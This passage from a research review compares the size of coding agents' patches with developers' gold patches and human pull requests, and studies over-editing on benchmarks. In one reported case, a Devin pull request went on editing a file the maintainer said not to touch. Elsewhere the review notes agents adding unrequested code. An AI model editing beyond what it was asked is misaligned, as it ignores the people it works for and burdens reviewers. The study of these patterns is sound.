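Averaging the task ratios makes both submissions look roughly twice as large as the other method does. If the same held for the median leaderboard system, its ratio of 2.22 would fall to between 1.1 and 1.3 under the other method, close to what Goel and colleagues found outside test files. This estimate relies on only two submissions from 2024, and the studies may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the two results are compatible when patch size is counted the same way.

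For recent models in Copilot CLI, the whole patch is more than twice as large as the developers' fix because it includes tests, but its source code is usually somewhat shorter than theirs. The older leaderboard systems do seem to have written longer fixes than the developers, though how much longer depends heavily on the method of averaging. "Agents write patches twice as large" is therefore a poor summary of either study. Neither result establishes over-editing, since a longer fix may need its extra lines and a shorter one may still contain unnecessary edits.

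### Results on other benchmarks

The size of the gold patch also depends on how a benchmark's creators choose tasks, so the ratio of agent patch size to gold patch size can differ between benchmarks for the same agent. In September 2026, Shayanfar and colleagues compared patches from Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, with the gold patches on five benchmarks. They counted files, changed lines and functions for the 1,083 tasks the agent resolved.

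On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Gym Lite and FEA-Bench, the agent's median patch was about the size of the gold patch on all three measures. SWE-Gym Lite has bug reports from projects that are not in SWE-bench Verified, and FEA-Bench tasks involve adding functions or classes. On FeatBench, the agent's patches were larger than the gold patches on every measure, and on FeatureBench they were smaller.

The way these last two benchmarks were built probably explains the difference. FeatBench includes only pull requests in which the developers changed existing functions without adding or deleting any, so an agent that puts its new code in a separate helper function automatically goes beyond the gold patch. Its task descriptions also contain no implementation hints, whereas FEA-Bench gives the agent the names and signatures of the functions to write, which narrows its choices. Shayanfar and colleagues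 caution that the benchmarks differ in many other ways, and they did not test the same tasks with and without hints.

FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines of working code per task, and agents can pass the tests without restoring the comments in those lines. Some of the shorter patches may also be incomplete in ways the tests don't detect.

The near-parity on SWE-bench Verified is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 2.33 from Copilot CLI. Shayanfar and colleagues don't describe removing test files before counting, and a patch with a new test file would rarely match the gold patch in both files and lines. Claude Code may have left fewer tests in its patches under the prompts they used. A median over tasks is also less sensitive to a few very long patches than a ratio of sums. Either way, the near-parity is a reason not to treat 2.33 as a property of models in general, because that ratio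 comes from one harness and one set of instructions.

The larger Claude models' resolved patches more often touched about as many files as the gold patch. The share on all five benchmarks was 54% for Opus 4.6, 41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 17% for Haiku 4.5. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, which ran in a different harness, 60% to 70% of resolved patches touched more than twice as many files as the gold patch. When the gold patch changes one file, such patches touch at least two extra files.

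SWE-bench Pro offers a test with much larger gold patches. Goel and colleagues graded two models there and counted code units instead of lines:

| Model | Tasks compared | Code units per task, agent | Code units per task, gold patch | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 345 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 272 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 0.72 |

In the SWE-bench Pro comparison, both OpenAI models made about a quarter fewer separate code changes than the developers. Agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified also average fewer code units than the gold patches, about 2.2 against 2.8, although easier tasks weigh more heavily in the agents' average. The SWE-bench Pro comparison did not include the Gemini Flash models, whose fixes were longer than the developers' on the smaller tasks.

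The DeepSWE results describe what agents' patches contain but not how their length compares with the reference patches. At least 56% of the units in agents' patches are code. Tests make up 26% of the edits agents add beyond the necessary code, compared with 61% on SWE-bench Verified, so leaving out test files would do less on DeepSWE to bring an agent's patch close to the size of the necessary change.

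### When agents change less than the developers

Some agent patches are smaller because they change one file where the developers changed several. *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* looked at the 71 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose gold patches touch more than one file. Of these tasks, 29 had been resolved by at least one of ten leading systems, and for 20 of those 29, at least one successful patch changed only one file.

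In one Django task about sending email, the gold patch changes five files. Seven systems resolved the task, and six of them changed only one file, which was among those five, apart from scripts they left behind. None of the seven patches changed three of the developers' files, which deal with validation, text encoding and HTML. The developers may have been tidying up related code while fixing the bug, as they often do in gold patches.

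The second file that a gold patch changes is sometimes optional. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the gold patch changes a library module and an example script that demonstrates it. All four systems that resolved the task left the example unchanged. A maintainer might want the example updated, but the fix works without that change.

In other cases, the agents fixed the problem in a different place from the developers. The gold patch for another scikit-learn task changes two files, but four systems passed the tests by editing a third. Their patches may be neater solutions, or they may only treat a symptom. The post leaves that judgment to experts on each project but says many of these patches would probably need significant changes before maintainers accepted them.

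These tasks are too few to explain why agents write less source code overall. Multi-file gold patches make up 14% of SWE-bench Verified, and each of the ten systems resolved at most a quarter of them. Still, these tasks show that a size ratio below 1 can mean either a more concise fix or an incomplete one that passes the tests.

Workflow systems most clearly fit the description of agent patches as small and localised. Ceka and colleagues describe Agentless as making shorter, localised edits to single files, more like the developers' own solutions. The baseline models that Jimenez and colleagues tested when they introduced SWE-bench also tended to write small patches. Those models received a set of retrieved files and wrote the patch in one go, and they could not run code or leave scripts behind.

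Agents that can create files freely don't fit this description. In the same study by Ceka and colleagues, SWE-agent and OpenHands wrote patches several times as long as the developers' and spread them over more files. For most of the 2026 models, the source code in the patch is compact, but the whole patch usually has more lines than the developers' patch, most of them tests.

### What memorised gold patches do to the ratios

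When a model reproduces a memorised gold patch exactly, its source-code ratio on that task is 1, regardless of what it would have written on its own. This moves its overall ratio closer to 1, which understates how much longer or shorter than the gold patches its own fixes tend to be.

Memorisation has a modest effect on the ratio unless it is widespread. The table shows the ratio a model would need on the remaining tasks to produce its overall ratio if it reproduced some gold patches exactly and those patches were of average size.

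| Observed source-code ratio | If it copied one fifth | If it copied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 (the highest of the 18 models) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 0.86 (the median model) | 0.825 | 0.72 |

The median of the task ratios, 1.00 for source code, is more easily distorted by exact copies of the gold patch. If the other tasks have ratios on both sides of 1, a group of copies in the middle will keep the median at 1, even when the model's own fixes vary widely in length.

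Ceka and colleagues had a language model sort resolved patches by their similarity to the gold patch. For AutoCodeRover and Agentless, 26% to 27% were identical to it apart from spacing, layout and comments. These matches could occur without memorization, because many of the fixes are tiny and a correction like the one to Django's username rule has few other natural forms. On the easiest tasks, about half of these systems' resolved patches matched the gold patch or differed only in details such as names and values.

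A fairer test measures the same model on tasks it is less likely to have seen. GPT-5.6 Luna has a source-code ratio of 0.74 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.73 on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found less contamination. If memorised patches were pulling the ratio strongly towards 1, it should be clearly lower on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison is rough, because one ratio is based on lines and the other on blocks of code, and the tasks differ in size, but it suggests that Luna's shorter fixes do not come from memorisation.

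## Agent and human pull requests in real repositories

Agents and developers fix the same bugs on a benchmark but rarely in a working project, because once an agent has opened a pull request for an issue, people have little reason to write a second fix. Without a gold patch, researchers compare agentic pull requests, whose changes a coding agent wrote, with pull requests written by people. The two groups cover different work in partly different projects, so a difference in size may have nothing to do with how sparingly an agent edits.

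The comparison also counts tests on both sides, because human pull requests, unlike gold patches, include them.

### The AIDev dataset

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. It covers five agents, and the search for their pull requests relied on the traces each one leaves:

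| Agent | Trace |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starts with `codex/` |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starts with `copilot/`, and the account is Copilot's |
| Cursor | Branch name starts with `cursor/` |
| Devin | The account is `devin-ai-integration[bot]` |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" |

A pull request drops out of the agentic group if a developer renames the branch or deletes the co-author line. The co-author line is also weak evidence of who did the work. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the dataset to study performance improvements in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* They label a pull request AI-assisted if that line is the only sign of an agent, and exclude it from both the agentic and human groups.

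The first version of AIDev had 456,535 agentic pull requests, and Codex had written 90% of them within about five weeks of its launch. The later version, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*, has 932,791 pull requests and ends on 1 August 2025. Only a curated subset includes the diffs needed to measure size. It has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. Codex wrote 65% of the subset, so results pooled across the five agents mostly reflect Codex's pull requests.

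The human comparison set has 6,618 pull requests from 818 projects with at least 500 stars. The first version of AIDev applied the same threshold to its curated agentic pull requests. The later version lowered the threshold for agents to 100 stars but left the human set unchanged, so the human pull requests now come from more popular projects on the whole. The human set also lacks commits and diffs, as Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*. Each research team has to download those itself, so counts may differ between teams.

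"Human" here means only that a pull request showed none of the five traces. Peng and colleagues checked more closely 28,127 performance-related pull requests that the usual rules classed as human, and removed 3,447 (12%) because of signs such as a bot account, an AI co-author or a link to an agent session. They add that a pull request without such signs may still contain AI-written code. If agents wrote part of the human group, any real difference between the groups will look smaller than it is.

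### The size results

Three studies from 2026 compare the sizes of the two groups. Two of them report Cliff's delta, a measure of how far one group's values tend to exceed the other's:

```text
delta = P(agentic pull request is larger) − P(human pull request is larger)
```

The probabilities are for one pull request drawn at random from each group. A delta of zero means neither group tends to be larger, and +1 means every agentic pull request is larger than every human one. By convention, a delta within about 0.15 of zero is negligible. Delta uses only the order of the values, so a few very large pull requests barely affect it.

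| Study | Pull requests compared | Commits | Files | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and Ghaleb | 31,268 agentic, 6,135 human, all closed | Medians 1 and 2 | Medians 3 and 4 | Medians 90 and 88 |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | 24,014 agentic, 5,081 human, all merged | −0.54 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 of each, all merged | +0.06 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

The agentic figure comes first in the medians, and the other values are deltas. The difference in lines is not statistically significant in the first or third study.

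*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that the median agentic pull request changes as many lines as the median human one, but in fewer files, directories and commits. Both medians are far above the average of roughly 13 changed lines for gold patches in SWE-bench Verified, probably because real pull requests include tests and more often add features.

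Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, report a clear gap, with human pull requests larger than agentic ones on every measure. They print the deltas for this gap as positive numbers, but the table here reverses the signs so that negative values mean the human side is larger. A delta of −0.32 for lines means that a random human pull request is longer than a random agentic one about 66% of the time, with ties split evenly.

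These two results are hard to reconcile, because the studies seem to use the same data. Pham and Ghaleb's merge rates, 76.80% for agents and 82.82% for people, imply 24,014 and 5,081 merged pull requests, exactly the numbers in the other study. The samples would then differ only in that Pham and Ghaleb also include rejected pull requests. Those are too few to cancel a gap of that size unless they have a very large gap in the opposite direction.

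A more likely explanation is that the studies count changed lines differently. Ogenrwot and Businge add up the lines changed in every commit of a pull request, whereas a reviewer normally sees only the net difference between the code before and after the pull request. If one commit adds 50 lines and the next deletes them, the sum is 100 and the net change is zero. Human pull requests typically have more commits, so summing inflates their size more. Pham and Ghaleb do not state how they counted lines.

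Merge commits can add far more, because when developers update their branch with the latest work from the main project, the resulting commit can list everything their colleagues changed in the meantime. In an earlier pilot study of 428 performance pull requests from AIDev, Peng and colleagues removed 10,166 of 15,284 change records because they came from merge commits. Before the removal, the human pull requests averaged 89 records each and the agentic ones 22. Ogenrwot and Businge do not describe removing merge commits.

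The study's commit totals also contradict its finding that human pull requests have more commits. It counts 440,295 commits in the agentic group, about 18 per pull request, and 23,242 in the human group, about five per pull request. AIDev lists only 88,576 commits for the whole curated subset, so the agentic total probably counts each changed file in a commit separately. It is unclear whether the mistake affects only the printed total or also the deltas, so the gap in this study deserves less weight than its sample size suggests.

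Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used a better comparison group than AIDev's human set. They collected all closed pull requests from 489 Python projects in which agents had been active, up to 20 November 2025. For each project, they divided the period of agent activity into four equal parts, then drew equal numbers of merged agentic and human pull requests from each part. Both groups therefore come from the same projects at about the same stage. The agentic pull requests touch slightly fewer files, and the difference in lines almost disappears.

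In all four periods of the same study, the average agentic pull request changes fewer lines than the average human one, but the difference is statistically significant only in the third period, where delta is a negligible −0.08. In the first period, delta even indicates that agentic pull requests tend to be slightly larger. A few very large human pull requests would produce this pattern.

### Differences between agents and tasks

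The overall result is near zero, but the agents differ from one another. The deltas below, from the study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, compare each agent's merged pull requests with human ones. Positive values mean the agent's are larger. The shares of bug fixes and new features are calculated from counts that *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports for AIDev's curated subset.

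| Agent | Pull requests in the subset | Bug fixes | New features | Delta, files | Delta, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 20% | 46% | −0.04 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 40% | 33% | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 26% | 39% | +0.03 (n.s.) | +0.27 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 27% | 40% | −0.13 | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| Claude Code | 459 | 25% | 54% | +0.26 | +0.29 |

Values marked "n.s." are not statistically significant. Claude Code's pull requests are larger than human ones in both files and lines, and Copilot's are smaller in both. Claude Code also has the highest share of new features, and Copilot has the highest share of bug fixes. Features usually take more code than fixes, so the tasks people give each agent could explain much of the contrast in size. This evidence is only suggestive, because the task shares cover all programming languages, while the deltas cover only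 Python projects. Claude Code's deltas are based on at most 166 merged pull requests.

Whether Devin's pull requests look large depends on which human pull requests they are compared with. They have clearly more lines than the human ones they are matched with, while those from Codex have slightly fewer. But Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no significant difference in lines when they compared the two agents directly. The two sets of human pull requests must therefore differ, probably because developers in projects that use Devin open smaller ones. Ogenrwot and Businge describe Devin's edits as consistently small and localised, but they compared every agent with a single pooled human group, so both descriptions of Devin can be accurate.

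None of the three size studies isolates bug fixes, which would be the most useful category because the benchmarks consist mostly of them. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues sort agentic pull requests into 24 topics, such as documentation, testing and logging, but have no topic for bug fixes. Pham and Ghaleb relate the type of task to the number of commits. Documentation pull requests have about 26% fewer commits than new features, test pull requests have 28% fewer and refactorings have 15% more. In their data, the third and fourth most common tasks are documentation and tests for agents, and routine maintenance and build changes for people. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that this difference in tasks helps explain why agentic pull requests have fewer commits.

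Even with size figures for each type of task, a weak point would be the task labels, many of which a language model assigned from the text of the pull request. Peng and colleagues checked AIDev's labels against 28 pull requests they had classified by hand and found that the labels identified only 53% of the performance improvements. The sample is tiny and covers one category, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing patch sizes within a task type.

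### Pull requests by the same developers

Comparing pull requests from the same developers removes some of these differences. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 pull requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had opened in the same projects without it. When there were too few recent matches, it included older ones, from as far back as April 2024. According to Pham and Ghaleb, the agentic pull requests in this study introduced more code, in line with the later result for Claude Code.

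The types of work help explain why. The researchers read 213 agentic and 221 human pull requests, all merged, and labeled each with every purpose it served.

| Purpose | Agentic | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| New feature | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Refactoring | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Documentation | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| Tests | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| More than one purpose | 39.9% | 12.2% |

Bug fixes and features are each as common among agentic pull requests as among human ones, but agentic pull requests are more than three times as likely to combine several kinds of work. The extra work is often tests, as it is on benchmarks. Bug fixes that also change tests make up 7.7% of the agentic sample, or about a quarter of its bug fixes.

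However, Watanabe and colleagues could not see what the developers had asked the agents to do. A developer who finds tests tedious may skip them when working alone but tell the agent to write them. If an agent's pull request fixes a bug, tidies the surrounding code and adds tests, the agent could have exceeded its instructions or followed them exactly. The study compares work from the same developers but on different tasks, and none of the studies discussed here matches agent and human changes to the same issue in a live project.

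### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

People choose which tasks to give an agent, and the products encourage different choices. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that Copilot works from GitHub issues assigned by maintainers, while Devin receives tasks through the chat service Slack or a web interface. A written issue is likely to be narrower than a chat message, though nobody has measured this. If people give agents the small, well-defined tasks and keep the large, loosely defined ones, agents' pull requests will look small even when they contain unnecessary edits.

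The request that led to an agent's pull request is usually missing from the data. AIDev records titles, descriptions, reviews and diffs but not prompts. It lists 4,923 links to issues for its 33,596 curated agentic pull requests, so at most 15% have an issue that describes the requested change. Even then, the developer may have given the agent further instructions privately.

Pull request size also depends on how people divide their work. Li and colleagues found a developer who had opened 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, compared with 176 without one in the previous three years. At that pace, a job that would once have been one pull request may become several small ones, and the size of any one of them would then be a poor measure of how much code the whole job took.

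Developers can edit an agent's branch before merging it, so the final diff may be partly theirs. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of merged agentic pull requests had changed between submission and merging, about the same as the 41.5% for human ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a developer who wrote in a Codex pull request for a project called Kiln that Codex "did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot", and who eventually closed it unfinished. Revisions can make a pull request larger or smaller, and anyone who measures only the final diff attributes them all to the agent.

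The projects are not typical either. Yoshioka and colleagues note that AIDev leaves out projects that forbid AI-written contributions. Some of these may have strict views about the scope of a change. In Yoshioka and colleagues' data, the same account opened and merged the pull request in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. People who merge their own work have less reason to keep it short for someone else. These merges also don't show that an independent maintainer approved of the extra lines.

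Most of the results describe agents from the first half of 2025. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compares how quickly projects deal with agent and human pull requests. Its median agent pull request dates from 11 June 2025, although the researchers collected the human outcomes a year later. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data extend to November 2025, which predates all the leading models of late 2026.

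Peng and colleagues assembled the most recent collection by following AIDev's 2,807 projects until 1 June 2026. They found 78,696 agentic pull requests, more than twice as many as in the curated subset, so the size studies probably miss over half of the agents' work in these projects. They also fixed two faults in the earlier comparisons by applying the same popularity threshold to both groups and drawing equal numbers from each week. But they examined only performance improvements, which make up less than 2% of the agentic pull requests they found. The larger collection could support an up-to-date comparison of bug fixes.

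### What group comparisons can say about over-editing

The group comparisons are good evidence about the size of the pull requests that projects receive. Through 2025, agentic pull requests in popular open-source projects were not generally longer than human ones, and they touched slightly fewer files. This is evidence against the idea that agents routinely send reviewers oversized changes, but the comparisons don't measure how many pull requests a reviewer receives.

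Comparing the sizes of these pull requests does not establish whether agents over-edit, because nobody knows how many lines each task needed. Suppose the typical human task needs 90 changed lines and the developer writes 90, while the typical agent task needs 60 and the agent also writes 90. The medians are identical, but the typical agent pull request is 50% longer than necessary. If the tasks were swapped, agents could write larger pull requests than people without changing any unnecessary lines.

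Indirect evidence has the same problem. Pham and Ghaleb tracked functions and classes after pull requests had introduced them. Later changes removed 7.3% of those from agents, after a median of three days, and 4.1% of those from people, after a median of 34 days. Code removed within days may have been unnecessary from the start, but Pham and Ghaleb attribute the difference to agents doing more documentation and test work, which changes quickly. One of their examples is a function removed two days after it appeared in a documentation change.

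Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also describe a pull request that Devin opened for the `instructor` library, in which the agent changed a file the maintainer wanted left alone. The maintainer wrote "Don't edit this file at all", found that the next version still contained some of the changes, and asked for them to be fully reversed before merging. The net diff of the merged pull request would omit this unwanted edit, while a sum over commits would count it twice.

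## Repairs of bugs whose smallest fix is known

A human patch may change more code than necessary to fix a bug. To have a small fix that is certain to work, researchers can introduce the bug themselves. They alter a working function in one or two places and ask a model to repair it. Reversing those alterations fixes the bug, so researchers can compare the model's patch with that reversal to measure how much extra code it changed.

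In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) built 400 such tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python exercises with reference solutions and tests. They inserted bugs into the solutions using 14 kinds of change, such as turning `<` into `<=`, shifting a list index by one or changing `True` to `False`. They kept a task only if the altered function failed its tests. Of the 400 tasks, 232 had one inserted bug and 168 had two.

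The functions average 10.4 lines of executable code, and the longest has 34. Zhu and colleagues call undoing the damage the "gold repair". It takes a single token edit (a token is one name, number, operator or punctuation mark) in 50.2% of the tasks and never touches more than two lines.

Each model received a description of the function, the damaged code and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function," but not the tests. It returned the whole function. The word "complete" could lead a model to add extra code, so the request may inflate the results a little.

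The gold repair is not always the smallest one that passes. When a function has two injected bugs, the function as a whole must fail its tests, but each bug need not cause a failure on its own. The tests may therefore catch only one of the bugs, and a model that fixes just that one changes less than the gold repair does. Such cases can't create a false impression of over-editing.

### Excess edit distance

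Zhu and colleagues measure how far the model moved from the damaged code and subtract the distance it had to move:

```text
excess = d(model's repair, damaged code) − d(gold repair, damaged code)
```

Here, d is the edit distance between the two versions, measured in tokens and divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count.

Suppose a function should add up all prices above a limit, and the injected bug has turned `>` into `>=`:

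```python
total = 0
for x in prices:
    if x >= limit:
        total += x
return total
```

This body has 18 tokens. Three repairs that all work score very differently:

| Repair | Token edits | Tokens in the longer version | d | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change `>=` back to `>` | 1 | 18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| The same, plus `if not prices: return 0` at the top | 7 | 24 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| `return sum(x for x in prices if x > limit)` | 12 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

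The last repair has the least code but the highest excess because the measure tracks how much of the existing function a model changed, not how long the result is. Dividing by the length of the longer version also keeps the score below 1, however much code a model adds.

A second measure, added cognitive complexity, is the repaired function's score for branches, loops and nesting minus the gold repair's score. Both measures cover only repairs that pass the tests.

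### How much the models changed

One task has an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Its version passes the same five tests as the one-line change. Zhu and colleagues gave this task to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranges from 2 to 60.

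Over all 400 tasks, the average excess across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting is 0.195. The table shows some of these combinations, including those with the lowest and highest excess.

| Model | Functions repaired | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 91.2% | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.3, reasoning | 86.3% | 0.097 | 0.09 |
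| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 High, reasoning | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 72.3% | 0.395 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 High, reasoning | 71.3% | 0.438 | 3.83 |

GPT-5.5 High's excess is more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Zhu and colleagues cite GPT-5.5 as evidence that a model can have a high success rate and still make needlessly large edits. Their figures support this only weakly, because GPT-5.5 repaired 82.3% of the functions, close to the average of 81.5%, and every setting that repaired at least 85% had an excess below 0.15. On these tasks, models that repair more functions tend to make smaller edits. This may be partly because rewriting a function creates more chances to break something the tests check.

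Reasoning before answering has no consistent effect. It left GPT-5.5's excess at 0.30 and raised its added complexity from 0.79 to 1.02. It slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's excess and roughly halved its added complexity, but raised GPT-5.4's excess from 0.33 to 0.39.

Larger models don't reliably edit less either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the success rate generally rises with size, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Newer models don't always edit less. GPT-5.5 edits less than GPT-5, but Claude Opus 4.7 edits slightly more than Opus 4.6 when both use reasoning and slightly less when neither does.

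### What sets off a rewrite, and what it contains

To study the causes of over-editing, Zhu and colleagues made five damaged versions of each task and collected 10,000 repairs from five models. Of the 8,195 that passed, about a third changed no more tokens than the gold repair, and half had an excess of at most 0.1. Another 530 (6.5%) were outright rewrites with an excess of 0.5 or more, and GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of them.

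Wrong slice bounds, where code takes a stretch of a list that starts or ends one element off, had the highest average excess, at 0.353. List indexing (0.244) and sort order (0.239) came next. Models repaired 87.4% of the slice-bound bugs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models take a wrong boundary as a sign of a deeper problem, such as a missing check, and so treat the surrounding code as unreliable. The excess figure for slice bounds is uncertain because only three of the 400 main tasks contain such a bug, so it probably comes from a handful of functions.

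GPT-5.5 then sorted the 530 largest rewrites by what they contained. A repair can appear in several rows.

| Type of over-edit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 had to correct one check on numeric data and added JSON parsing and separate handling for strings and lists |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
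| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saved processor measurements as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 had to correct two numbers and built a richer plot with a legend, a grid and extra curves |
| Fallback data | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 hard-coded a list of common words in case the usual one was unavailable |

The processor example passes its tests, but it would break any program that reads the file one record at a time. Labels are also least reliable for this type of over-edit. When five models labelled the same 500 repairs, they agreed well on the other types but only moderately on this one.

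GPT-5.5 labelled its own repairs as well as those of the other four models. Excluding its repairs lowers the share of large rewrites that add defensive checks to 53.0% and raises the share that rewrite data flow to 69.7%. This implies that about 81% of GPT-5.5's own large rewrites add defensive checks, a much higher share than for the other four models.

### Whether people see the same excess

Zhu and colleagues tested whether reviewers care about excess token edits by showing three developers 100 pairs of passing repairs, each pair fixing the same bug, without naming the models. The developers chose which patch in each pair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original. Leaving out ties, the patch with fewer excess token edits matched the majority's choice in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. The patch that added less complexity matched it in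 only 72.7% and 69.2%.

The first result is more informative than the second. Asking which patch better preserves the original code is close to asking which one changed less of it, so high agreement on that question was almost guaranteed. The three developers also knew the researchers, though they didn't see the scores or the model names.

*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to make small repairs, likewise found that edit distance matches reviewers' judgements better than simpler measures of patch size do.

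A repair can also have a large excess because it is a valid fix that differs from the gold repair. One annotator read 100 passing repairs with high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79, valid alternative fixes in 17 and no clear answer in four. Of the 96 clear cases, 82.3% were over-edited, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.5% to 88.6%. So even with a known fix for comparison, roughly one high score in six does not reflect over-editing.

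### Precision on generated bugs

Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, also inject bugs into working programs but have language models invent them. Their main set has 5,751 tasks with one to four single-line bugs each. They score precision, the share of a model's edited lines that were needed to fix the bugs, and recall, the share of bugs it fixed. If a model edits ten lines and one of them alone would have fixed the only bug, its precision is 10%. A fix that needs up to two more lines than the reference still gets full credit.

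Every model was told to make minimal edits, unlike in the results above. A second set, PDB-Wild, has 484 tasks with bugs that span several lines.

| Set | Model | Precision | Tasks passing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.7% |
| Single-line bugs | GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 76.1% |
| PDB-Wild | Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| PDB-Wild | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.1% |
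| PDB-Wild | GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 84.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 again edits more sparingly than GPT-5.5. Since the two benchmarks use different bugs and different measures, the gap is unlikely to come from either one's design. But here GPT-5.5 passes more tasks than Opus, so this set is better evidence that passing tasks and editing sparingly are separate qualities. Without the instruction to edit minimally, GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20% precision on a sample of the single-line tasks.

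The single-line scores come from a deliberately hard set of tasks, because Chai and colleagues removed 1,838 that at least seven of nine models had handled perfectly. On the full set, GPT-5.1-Codex reaches 50.3%, and the ranking of the models stays broadly the same. Experienced Python programmers' ratings of how targeted the patches were track precision fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

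In an early pilot, Chai and colleagues tried bugs made by simple operator changes, like the `>=` in the example above, but dropped them as too easy because leading models scored at least 90% on both precision and tests passed. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues, who found a lot of over-editing on bugs of that kind. The prompt is the most likely explanation, since asking for minimal edits reduces over-editing in both studies, but Chai and colleagues give too few details of the pilot to be sure.

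### Excess code that the tests never run

An older benchmark, from *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023), has 105 hand-written editing tasks. Its ExcessCode measure is the share of changed lines that the tests never run, and it needs no reference fix. By this measure, models barely over-edit when fixing errors. GPT-4 scored 0.05 on such tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.00. These figures are probably percentages rather than fractions, because several models scored above 1 elsewhere in the study.

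The low scores are weak evidence about over-editing, because a line can run without being necessary. A needless check at the top of a function runs in every test, so it isn't counted as excess. Goel and colleagues make the same objection to measures based on test coverage. Many of GPT-5.4's 60 extra lines would probably go uncounted for this reason.

Later scores don't distinguish models well either. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) reports 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4 in the original study, but each figure has a standard error of 0.09.

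### Artificial bugs and short functions

Injected bugs may not resemble the mistakes that people make. Chai and colleagues asked experts to tell their generated bugs from those in DebugBench, an existing collection, and the experts were right 55.0% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. This is weak evidence that the generated bugs are realistic, because Chai and colleagues describe DebugBench itself as synthetic.

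Real bugs offer a better check than injected ones. Zhu and colleagues ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the single-method bugs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. Its excess was 0.105, compared with 0.123 for a model of the same size on the injected Python bugs. But it repaired only 14.9% of the Java bugs, and the ones it repaired were probably among the easiest.

Some real bugs have fixes as small as those for the artificial ones. Yang and colleagues describe one from Defects4J in which a loop stops at the first option it should skip, and changing `break` to `continue` fixes it. A small open model rewrote the surrounding condition and moved another statement, and its patch failed the tests. After ordinary training on repairs, the model made the right change but added an unnecessary check for empty values.

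Precision also falls as programs get longer in Chai and colleagues' single-line set, so results on ten-line functions could understate the problem in larger files. PDB-Wild includes 228 tasks in source files with a median length of 378 lines, and the differences between models persist in the set as a whole.

None of these tasks requires a model to explore a repository to find the relevant files. In the closest experiment, models received the tests, the error messages and up to three attempts at 500 of the single-line tasks. More repairs passed, but precision did not improve, and even Anthropic's Claude Code harness reached only about 50%.

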